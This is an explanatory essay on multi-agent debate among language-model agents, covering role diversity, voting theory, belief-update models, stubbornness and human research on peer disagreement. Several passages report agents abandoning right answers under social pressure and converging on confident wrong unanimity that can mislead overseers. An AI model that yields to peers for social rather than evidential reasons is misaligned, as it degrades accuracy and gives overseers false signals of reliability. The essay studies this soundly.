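# Role diversity and correct consensus among AI agents: the trade-off

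## How agents debate, and why keeping them distinct can conflict with agreeing

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question separately, then spend one or more rounds reading one another's answers and answering again. An agent is a language model run with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, so three agents may be copies of a single model. Designers use debate to raise accuracy on mathematics and exam questions, find faults in code, and grade the output of other models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of the method, 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025.

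Designers often give agents different roles, on the theory that an agent with another task or viewpoint will notice what the rest miss. They also want a single final answer, and these two aims conflict. Agents can correct one another only if they sometimes change their answers, but if they yield too easily, they simply agree on whichever answer spread first. How much difference a designer should preserve therefore depends on why agents change their answers and how often the changes are improvements.

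### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a school problem that asks how many gems are in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In round 0, two copies of the model work alone. The first sets up its equation incorrectly and answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets the correct total, 595. A program then pastes each agent's full response into the other's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The first agent now accepts that there are 140 rubies but makes a mistake with the emeralds and answers 560, while the second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595.

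The agents may still disagree after the last round, so the designer also needs a rule for turning their answers into one output. The simplest is a majority vote. A stricter rule requires the agents to continue until they all give the same answer, usually with a cap on the number of rounds. Alternatively, a separate agent, the judge, reads the arguments and decides, as in proposals for human oversight of AI. Among the 97 designs with an explicit rule in the survey by Motger and colleagues, 46.4% used a majority vote, 20.6% required consensus and 13.4% had a judge evaluate the arguments. A vote can settle the output while a minority still disagrees, whereas a consensus rule prolongs the debate until the minority gives way or the rounds run out.

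Du and colleagues expected discussion among agents to improve answers by itself, much as a person checks a sum by doing it a second way. With three copies of GPT-3.5, debate got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, against 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion and 67.0% for a single agent. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) instead made agents oppose each other to counter a problem they named Degeneration-of-Thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer mostly produces reasons for keeping it when asked to reflect. One debater took the affirmative side, another was told to disagree with it, and a judge decided when to stop. On 200 trick questions in arithmetic, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% after self-reflection and 37.0% with the opposed debaters.

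The conflict between difference and agreement was already visible in 2023. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable" and found that prompts encouraging more stubbornness produced longer debates and better final answers. They also saw debates end in confident agreement on a wrong answer. Yet Liang and colleagues found that telling agents to disagree on every point worked less well than asking for milder opposition. Both papers used models far weaker than current ones, so their scores explain why people took up debate but are a poor guide to how much it improves answers today.

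### Five ways in which agents can differ

"Role diversity" covers several differences that designers often bundle together:

- Voice: the vocabulary, tone and style in which an agent writes.
- Assigned task: what the agent has to do, such as proposing an answer, criticising it, checking facts or judging.
- Position: the answer or side that the agent holds or has orders to defend, as when one agent prosecutes a news item as fake and another defends it as genuine.
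- Information: documents, tools or earlier messages that one agent has and the others lack.
- Underlying model: the trained network itself, and with it a stock of knowledge and habitual mistakes.

Debate designs vary the agents' instructions more often than their underlying models. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues counted, 53.6% gave the agents distinct personas, but only 27.8% used different models in the same debate. The "doctor", "lawyer" and "sceptic" on a panel are thus commonly the same model with different instructions.

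Voice is probably the easiest of these differences to lose. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages and found that ChatGPT adapted to its users' style far more than people adapt to one another's. If agents do the same among themselves, the members of a panel will soon sound alike. That need not matter much. If one agent drafts a company's accounts and another audits them, the auditor may pick up all of the draft's phrasing and still have the bank statements, the job of finding errors, and a different view of whether the books balance.

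Debate can also reduce disagreement between agents without leading them to share the same reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that after a round of standard debate, agents could contradict one another less while their reasoning also overlapped less. Transcript similarity and the number of matching answers are therefore both weak evidence of whether the agents still judge independently.

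### Entrainment and legitimate agreement

Two agents can reach the same answer through legitimate agreement or through entrainment. In legitimate agreement, they converge because evidence or arguments favour the answer. In entrainment, they converge because of exposure to a partner's words or stance, not because of the reasons offered. Whether the answer is correct does not show which process occurred, since agents can argue well from misleading evidence and reach a wrong answer, and an agent can copy a right answer without weighing any reasons for it.

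Language models have at least one low-level tendency that could produce entrainment. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, showed that a model assigns a higher probability to any token (a word or piece of a word) that has already appeared in its prompt, however irrelevant. If the random word "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of mangoes, for example, "Promotion" becomes a likelier answer. The effect can multiply such a word's probability by 10 to 100, but that probability usually starts between one in a hundred thousand and one in a thousand, so the right answer often remains more likely. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment and disclaim any connection with the way human speakers adopt each other's words. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the measurement to whole sentences, calculating how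 much the average log-probability per token that a model gives a sentence changes when the sentence is already in the prompt. A debate pastes peers' answers into the prompt, so those answers may become somewhat more likely merely by being there, though neither paper establishes that debating agents change their answers for this reason.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, drew a related distinction between two kinds of influence on people. Normative influence leads someone to conform with another's positive expectations, while informational influence leads them to accept what another says as evidence about reality. In their experiment, 101 students compared the lengths of lines after hearing or seeing the judgments of three other supposed participants, who were unanimously and plainly wrong on 12 trials in each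 of two series. Students who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the false majority, and those who answered by pressing buttons behind partitions made 5.92. Students behind partitions who were competing as a group for theatre tickets made 12.47, even though the prize went to the most accurate groups. Those who first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper made between 1.37 and 2.52, depending on the condition. The lines and the false answers were the same throughout, so these differences seem to come more from social pressure and commitment than from evidence. Deutsch and Gerard added that the two kinds of influence commonly occur together.

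Normative influence clearly counts as entrainment. Informational influence is harder to classify, because a peer's bare answer can itself be evidence. An agent that switches after seeing four others give the same answer may be reasoning well if the four reached it independently. If all four are copies of one model with the same blind spot, their agreement adds little evidence, but the switch looks the same from outside.

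Questions with no right answer can help separate normative from informational influence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that other participants preferred the other. Four of the six models switched more often when the prompt described the ballot as named instead of anonymous, and five did so when it added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Making the vote public adds no information about the fruit, so the extra switching fits the definition of normative influence. However, the choice was trivial and the preference came from the prompt, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions with a correct answer. Asking the model why it switched would not be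 a reliable replacement for this kind of experiment. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) argues that when GPT-4 cites "Bayesian reasoning" for following others, it is likely reproducing patterns from its training text and not reporting a motive.

### Counting what exchange gains and loses

Whatever the cause of a switch, its effect on accuracy is a matter of arithmetic. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, call it beneficial adoption when an agent drops a wrong answer for a peer's right one, and harmful adoption when it drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one. The two rates need different denominators. Any agent with a right answer can lose it if some peer is wrong, but an agent with a wrong answer can adopt a right one only if some peer has it. This restriction bites. In their main experiment, about half of the wrong agents that kept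 their answer when asked to reconsider alone had no correct peer to learn from. The number of right answers that exchange adds is then

net gain = (wrong agents who can see a right answer × beneficial adoption rate) − (right agents × harmful adoption rate).

In a hypothetical case, 100 agents are spread over many small debates. Before the exchange, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and 20 of the wrong agents can see a right answer. The beneficial rate is 0.4 and the harmful rate is 0.1.

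| Case | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 2 |
| Both rates halved | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 60 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Only the harmful rate halved | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 60 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 3 | 5 |
| Starting rates, but 30 wrong agents can see a right answer | 30 × 0.4 = 12 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 6 |

Making every agent more stubborn, meaning more inclined to keep its own answer whatever its peers say, corresponds to halving both rates. This prevents three losses but also four gains. If stubbornness multiplies both rates by the same fraction, it multiplies the net gain by that fraction and cannot change its sign. Had the harmful rate been 0.2, exchange would have caused a net loss of four right answers, and halving both rates would have reduced that loss to two. Uniform stubbornness therefore helps only where exchange does net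 harm, and in those cases skipping the exchange is the best policy of this kind.

Role diversity matters for the last row of the table. Agents with different information or different underlying models may be wrong on different questions, so an agent with a wrong answer is more likely to see a right one from another agent. This helps only if agents remain willing to adopt the right answer when they see it.

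A group that is already accurate has more right answers to lose. With 90 agents right and 10 wrong, and all 10 able to see a right answer, the same starting rates yield four gains and nine losses. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for a pair of agents that clean data tables, one proposing and one criticising. Debate helps when it is more likely to correct a wrong output than to spoil a right one, so a better proposer needs a more reliable critic. Debate raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score for detecting errors in tables from 0.191 to 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the task was writing a cleaning procedure, where objections are harder to verify, scores fell for all four models tested, though none of the falls was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

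The formula does not account for right answers that no agent held in round 0, which Du and colleagues saw emerge from some debates, or for changes an agent would have made if simply asked again. Hao and colleagues measured these changes with a no-peer control, in which the agent reconsiders without seeing any other answer. A gain among individual agents also does not always change the group's vote, so Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted gains and losses among majority answers. Three copies of the model GLM-4.6 answered 200 exam questions and began with a correct majority on 152. Debate overturned 6 of those and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong majorities, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% even though 11 majorities had changed.

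Li and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every group had kept its round 0 majority, the extreme case of stubbornness. For GLM-4.6, this policy would have saved one question. Across their main set of debates, covering fourteen models, it would have prevented 251 losses but also 804 corrections. Unanimity also matters, because an overseer may read it as a sign of reliability. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that debate among three agents increased wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all three give the same wrong answer, even for models whose accuracy rose by about a percentage point.

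Debate sometimes does clear net harm. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of ten agents running a Ministral model worked through hard arithmetic problems. Revising in isolation succeeded where debate failed on 33.3% of all the problems in the test, while the reverse happened on only 5.7%. Of the 100 problems that only isolated revision solved, there were 96 where at least one agent had the right answer after the first round of debate, and 56 where a majority had it. More stubborn agents would probably have done better there.

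When exchange between agents helps more than it harms, a designer has to reduce harmful changes of answer without reducing beneficial ones. This requires agents that can distinguish a sound reason to change an answer from the mere fact that another agent disagrees.

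## What the mathematics of voting and belief change predicts

A designer who has collected several agents' answers could simply take a vote. Debate is worth the extra computation only if it produces better answers than that vote, so the theory starts with how good a vote can be.

### What a vote gains from independent voters

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how accurate majority votes are on questions with two options. His jury theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently and that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

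If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With seven such voters, the majority is right 87.4% of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

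Three perfect copies of one voter always give the same answer, so their majority is right 70% of the time and the extra two add nothing. Agents that run on the same model usually fall somewhere between copies and independent voters. To say where, score each voter 1 when right and 0 when wrong, let v be the variance of that score, and let r be the correlation between any two voters' scores. The share of right votes among n voters then has variance

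(1 / n²) × [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] = v × [1 + (n − 1) r] / n.

For m independent voters the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

| Correlation r | 3 voters | 10 voters | Upper limit for any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding agents never raises m above 1 / r. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. This is the statistical case for role diversity, but it applies only to differences that change which questions an agent gets wrong. Giving copies of one model different voices may leave r unchanged.

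The formula matches the variance of the vote share, but that variance does not fully determine how often the majority is right. If three voters copy one another on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, r is 0.5 and the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Other patterns of copying with the same r give different percentages.

With more than two options, a group can vote for the right answer even if each agent is right less than half the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough group of identical, independent agents will almost always elect the right answer if each agent is more likely to pick it than any other answer. For example, agents meet this condition if they pick the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. The guarantee starts to apply only when the number of agents exceeds K / Δ²,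 where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. Here that means more than 100 agents, far more than most debates use.

### What unanimity is worth as evidence

To an overseer who does not know the answer, agreement among three agents is stronger evidence if they answered independently than if two of them copied the third. On a question with two options that seemed equally likely beforehand, three independent agents with 70% accuracy are all right with probability 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.027. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. With copying, that probability falls to 70%. Copying also makes unanimity more common, raising it from 37% of questions to 100%.

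Debate can produce a case in between. Suppose that three agents answer independently and that any lone dissenter then joins the other two. Every debate ends in consensus, and the consensus is right 78.4% of the time because it is always the round 0 majority. An overseer who treats the final answers as three independent judgments will overestimate this accuracy at 93%. Checking the round 0 answers would correct the mistake, because debates that were unanimous from the start end with the right answer 93% of the time, while those that began with a two-to-one split do so only 70% of the time.

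Having more options can make agreement stronger evidence that an answer is correct. If the 30% of wrong answers are spread evenly over three wrong options, three independent agents all choose the same wrong one with probability 3 × 0.1³ = 0.003, and a unanimous answer is right about 99% of the time. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, that figure falls back towards 93%, even when the agents are independent.

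### Why exchanging answers can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues built a model of debate in which agents read one another's answers, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and on average gain nothing. Each agent's belief is a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. Suppose that five identical agents each start with weight 3 on the right answer and weight 2 on a wrong one. A round then runs as follows:

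1. Each agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that sum to one. With weights of 3 and 2, the right answer gets 60% on average. Weights of 30 and 20 would also average 60%, but the draws would vary less, which represents a firmer belief.
2. Each agent samples its answer from the probabilities it has drawn, so it is right 60% of the time.
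3. Each agent counts the answers it can see, including its own, and adds the counts to its weights. If four of the five answers are right, the weights become 7 and 3 and the belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If only one is right, they become 4 and 6 and the belief falls to 40%.

On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%, the same as the old one. The expected belief stays the same for any starting weights. An agent with total weight S and belief p has weight pS on the right answer. N answers from agents with the same belief add pN to that weight on average, so the expected new belief is (pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

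A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Belief can change during a debate, rising in 34% of groups and falling in 32%, but it has no tendency to move towards the truth.

A majority vote can become less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. After the exchange, all five agents in a lucky group believe the right answer at 70% or 80%, and all five in an unlucky group believe it at 50% or less, so their mistakes are now correlated. In this example, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 66.7% after it. If the agents continued until they all agreed, and their average accuracy stayed at 60%, the consensus would also be right 60% of the time, and voting would no longer improve on the average agent.

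The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents who all read one another meet this condition, and so does an agent that revises alone. Three agents in a chain, where the two at the ends read only the middle one, may not meet it, because they see different answers and their beliefs diverge.

Agents with different beliefs also break the condition, but the group may gain nothing from that. For example, if one agent has weights of 4 and 1 (80% belief in the right answer) and another has 2 and 3 (40%), their expected beliefs after reading each other are 74.3% and 45.7%. The weaker agent gains as much as the stronger one loses, so the average is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's pooled belief stays the same in this way when all agents read one another and carry the same total weight. Mixing models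 or roles may still make the round 0 mistakes less correlated, but the group can get that benefit by voting without any debate.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Five agents, running on one of two small models far weaker than current ones, answered seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the round 0 answers averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and debate did about equally well. Debate scored at most 0.7 points above the vote and at most 1.6 points below it.

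Debate among agents with personas had mixed results. A panel that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% by voting alone. On school mathematics, a panel that included a "lawyer" and an "economist" scored 80.3% with debate, compared with 93.7% by voting alone.

The average agent's accuracy stayed roughly flat from round 1 onwards on most benchmarks, as expected of a martingale, but for Qwen on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, a lone Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the average agent in a debate scored 54.0% after round 1. The theory doesn't predict this drop, so for these agents it seems to describe later rounds better than the first exchange.

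Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the answers. With the extraction method that Du and colleagues had used, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When agents had to mark their final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect answers that became easier to parse.

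### When a right answer counts for more than a wrong one

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that debate beats a vote on the initial answers. In the paper's model, agents hold beliefs about "latent concepts", which are possible ways to understand the question. When an agent reads a response, it raises its belief in the concepts that make that response likely and lowers its belief in the others. It then answers according to its updated beliefs.

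Hu and colleagues' result depends mainly on two of their assumptions. The first is that, for every agent, the true concept fits the question better than any other concept does. The second is that at least one round 0 response fits the true concept better than it fits any rival concept. Later work calls such a response a correct seed. Hu and colleagues prove that agents who read a set of responses with a correct seed are more likely to answer correctly in the next round than agents who read a set without one.

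The two theories differ in whether a right answer influences its readers more than a wrong one. Hu and colleagues assume that it does, by supposing that every agent's own understanding of the question already favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the theories by treating exchange as neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when one of them has a correct seed. But the presence of a right answer cannot fully explain the difference. In the five-agent example above, 99% of groups contain at least one right answer, and the expected belief still does not move, because a right answer adds one to the count just as a wrong answer does.

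Even with that assumption, their proof does not show that debate beats the vote. It treats the accuracy of the initial vote as the accuracy of the average agent plus a small error term, which they expect to become negligible in large groups. For independent agents, Condorcet's theorem implies that this term grows with the group. With seven agents who are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 87.4% of the time, so the term is 17.4 percentage points. To beat that vote, a debate that ends in unanimity would have to raise the average agent's accuracy above 87.4%.

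The proof also moves from "better than a round with no seed" to "better than the previous round", which does not follow. Suppose the question leads an agent to favour the right reading by 3 to 1, and each response the agent reads shifts the odds by a factor of two towards the reading it supports. One right response and four wrong ones leave odds of 3 × 2 to 2⁴, or 6 to 16. The agent's belief in the right reading falls from 75% to 27%, although a correct seed was present.

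In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, groups of seven judges debated for up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher than the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in six and the same in one, though many of the differences were smaller than their standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 77.8% to 81.8% on a test of judging how well responses follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a test of whether statements about sport are plausible. On one of the benchmarks, groups had mostly converged by round 2, with all seven judges right or all seven wrong, so taking a vote at that point adds almost nothing to asking one judge.

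Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already used the latent-concept framework and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They define a misconception as a wrong concept that, to a given model, fits more than half of the questions in some area better than the true concept does. Hu and colleagues' assumptions rule out such questions. Estornell and Liu prove that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more agents share the same misconception.

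They also prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the probability that another round of debate changes the interpretation the agents find most likely falls to zero. Likewise, when enough responses share one interpretation, they outweigh both the dissenting responses and the question itself, so the next answer depends only on that interpretation.

The numerical case above shows why this tendency is a mistake. The agent counted the four wrong responses as four independent votes. If they came from copies with the same blind spot, they should together have had the weight of one response. The odds would then have been 3 × 2 to 2, and the agent would have stayed at 75%.

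As a remedy, Estornell and Liu propose passing on only the responses that differ most from one another. They prove that this makes agents less likely to converge on a misconception that at least half of them share. But the rule works by reducing repetition, so it also reduces repetition of the majority's answer when that answer is correct.

### Stubbornness changes the spread of opinion, not its average

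In the count model, a firm starting belief makes an agent slower to change its mind, but that belief matters less as the counts from each round pile up. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed to describe opinion change in human groups, adds a pull towards the starting opinion that never fades. In each round an agent mixes the opinions around it with the opinion it started from:

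new opinion = (1 − θ) × weighted average of current opinions + θ × own starting opinion.

The number θ measures an agent's stubbornness, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) describes as attachment to the opinion it held when the discussion began. An agent with θ = 1 never changes its opinion. If every agent has θ = 0, the rule becomes the older DeGroot model, in which a connected group normally reaches consensus through repeated averaging. If the values are between 0 and 1 and every agent can influence every other, directly or through others, opinions settle at fixed weighted averages of the starting ones, usually without full agreement.

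Let the opinion be the probability that an agent gives to the right answer. Suppose that all agents are equally stubborn and that influence is balanced, meaning that the weights placed on each agent's opinion across the group add up to one. Averaging the rule over all agents then gives

new group average = (1 − θ) × current group average + θ × starting group average.

The two averages on the right start out equal, so the new average is the same number, and so is every later one. The table shows where three agents end up if they start at 90%, 60% and 30% and each listens equally to all three.

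| Stubbornness θ | Final beliefs in the right answer | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75%, 60%, 45% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 87%, 60%, 33% | 60% |

Making every agent equally stubborn thus preserves disagreement without improving or worsening the average belief. This resembles the martingale result because, as *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows, updating on counts with an added pull towards the agent's initial stance is exactly one Friedkin-Johnsen step.

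A narrower spread can still help individuals when the task is to estimate a number. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that people who gave more weight to the group's average opinion improved more, with correlations of 0.41 in one estimation game and 0.22 in another. Extreme guessers gain by moving towards the middle even if the middle does not move.

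Unbalanced influence matters because it changes how much each member's errors affect the group's result. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) treats starting opinions as estimates scattered around the true value. With non-negative influence, the average opinion of a Friedkin-Johnsen group stays correct in expectation, but its variance depends on how much each member's starting opinion contributes to it. For example, if three independent estimates have variances of 1, 4 and 4, equal contributions give the average a variance of 1. The best allocation gives the most precise member two thirds of the influence and reduces the variance to 0.67, while giving all the influence to one of the others raises it to 4.

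In human groups, the effect of concentrated influence also depends on members' initial estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that neither the shape of the network nor the distribution of initial estimates alone determines the effect of social influence.

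### Accuracy rises when the agents who yield are the ones who are wrong

Unequal stubbornness can move the average. If everyone listens equally to everyone, the Friedkin-Johnsen group average settles at the average of the starting beliefs weighted by stubbornness. Its change from the start is

change in group average = covariance of stubbornness and starting belief in the right answer / average stubbornness.

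Suppose the agents in the example with beliefs of 90%, 60% and 30% have stubbornness values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. The best-informed agent is then the hardest to move, and the group average rises from 60% to 72%. If the stubbornness values are reversed, the average falls from 60% to 48%. Average stubbornness is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how stubbornness is distributed among the agents.

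In the count model, total weight has the same effect as stubbornness. For the earlier pair of agents, with beliefs of 80% and 40%, the average belief after one exchange is expected to rise from 60% to 61.9% if the better agent has four times the other's total weight, and to fall to 58.1% if the worse agent does.

The models therefore all predict that exchange raises accuracy only if agents that are wrong are more likely to yield than agents that are right. Being in a minority is one easily observed sign of being wrong. When three independent agents with 70% accuracy split two to one on a question with two options, the dissenter is wrong 70% of the time. A policy of joining the majority raises the average agent's accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, but it cannot raise the group's accuracy above the 78.4% already achieved by the round 0 vote.

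Choi and colleagues tested two rules of this kind on Qwen. Under the first, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. Under the second, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, average accuracy was 75.2% under the first rule and 75.8% under the second. Both were better than ordinary debate (70.8%) but slightly worse than a vote with no debate (76.9%).

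They then made stubbornness depend on the truth by locking any agent that gave a right answer, so that only wrong agents could change. The average rose to 82.9%. This rule requires knowing the answer in advance, but it shows how much selective yielding could help. Practical methods need a substitute for the answer key, such as the agent's confidence or, as in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training that aligns an agent's private criticism of its peers with the truth.

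Some human data fit the prediction. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, one question asked for the length of the Swiss-Italian border, which is 734 km. The crowd's estimate was 302 km, and an estimate based on the people who resisted social influence was 714 km. For the number of assaults registered in Switzerland, the resisters' estimate was still about a third too low, while the crowd's was 60% too low. In Becker and Brackbill's theory and experiments, social influence reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks. If people simply averaged their estimates with others' and influence was balanced, the group could have improved only if those nearer the truth moved less than the rest.

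### What the models leave out

An agent may improve because it reconsiders its answer, regardless of what its peers said. The count model predicts no average gain from this, because an agent's belief is a martingale even when it revises alone. But in the experiments in *The Cost of Consensus*, repeated revision without peers substantially outperformed single answers.

Language models also have biases that counting and averaging do not capture. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) reports biases that are independent of the agents' initial opinions and adds a separate term to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to represent them. Averaging keeps opinions within the range of the starting ones, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families move outside it. A group may therefore settle on a view more extreme than any member's first answer,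 for reasons unrelated to which agents influenced which.

The largest omission from these models is the content of the arguments. In the count model, a complete proof and a lucky guess each add one to the tally. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, agents pass on their opinions without reasons. Hu and colleagues let the content of a response affect its readers, but only through a likelihood that their model takes as given, so the model cannot explain why a sound argument would persuade more than a fluent bad one.

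On some tasks the difference is probably large. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that debate raised the accuracy of majority answers by 52% on small logic puzzles and 32% on larger ones. Agents can check a proposed solution against the puzzle's clues, so one with the right answer can show a peer exactly where the peer went wrong. On a question of recall, such as who won a particular race, an agent may have little to offer beyond assertion, and a peer that has misremembered can assert the wrong name just as firmly.

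## What models of inquiry and studies of human groups say about stubborn members

When two people remember a fact differently, they may have no arguments to offer each other and know only that someone who seemed equally reliable gives a different answer. Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone who has equally good evidence and is about as likely to judge it correctly. They disagree about how much a person who finds no fault in their own reasoning should change their view when a peer disagrees.

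### When an equal's disagreement should change a belief

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they meet three conditions. They start from the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence), they update by Bayes' rule, and their resulting probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if they have seen quite different evidence.

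The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's possible states of information divide these situations into separate parts, and in every part that person gives the event the same probability, say 60%. The event's probability over all the situations is then also 60%. The same reasoning applies to the second person and the same situations, so the second person's probability must be 60% too.

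In Aumann's example, two people each toss the same coin once. Its bias is unknown, and they consider every bias equally likely beforehand. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed it once, they can infer each other's results by sharing their estimates, and both then move to 1/2.

A probability alone reveals less when neither person knows how many tosses the other made. Three heads and one tail also give 2/3. If the first person saw those four tosses and the second saw a single tail, their combined evidence supports 4/7, or 57%, and averaging their probabilities to get 50% would waste some of that evidence. Aumann's theorem implies that they would reach a common figure if they trusted each other, reasoned perfectly and kept exchanging revised probabilities. That figure could still be far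 from the truth, since a shared prior can be misleading.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), argue from this theorem that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Aumann was more cautious, noting that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

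Philosophers usually discuss a harder case, in which two peers have the same evidence and still disagree. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend conciliatory views, under which each peer should move substantially towards the other's opinion. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in their own answer.

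Elga argues that a person has no right to favour their own answer when they disagree with a peer. Someone who did so over many disagreements would count most of them as the peer's mistakes. They could then conclude that they were the better judge without having checked any of the answers, which would be absurd.

Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast position. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability, and one person correctly estimates 20% while the other misreads the evidence and estimates 80%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%, although one of them had made no mistake. If both had misread the evidence, at 70% and 90%, they would settle on 80%, even further from 20%. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but argues that it cannot replace the evidence about the question itself.

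One objection to Kelly's view is that the person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as the one who read it correctly. The dispute is therefore about whether good reasoning can justify confidence when the reasoner has no independent way to confirm that it is good. The mathematics of belief change favours the kind of group Kelly's view describes, in which only the mistaken members yield. Conciliatory views describe what people can do when they cannot tell who is mistaken.

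Both sides discount opinions that are not independent. Elga holds that a further opinion should move a person only to the extent that it is independent of those already counted, and Kelly gives more weight to a consensus among people who reached their views separately. The reason is that a copied opinion, like a copied vote, adds almost no evidence.

### Stubbornness and the search for evidence

The peer disagreement debate mostly takes the evidence as given. In research, what people believe also determines which evidence they collect. By 1900 several researchers had observed bacteria in the stomach, and some suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, because he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers turned to stomach acid instead, so few did the work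 that could have exposed his error. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory decades later and received the Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

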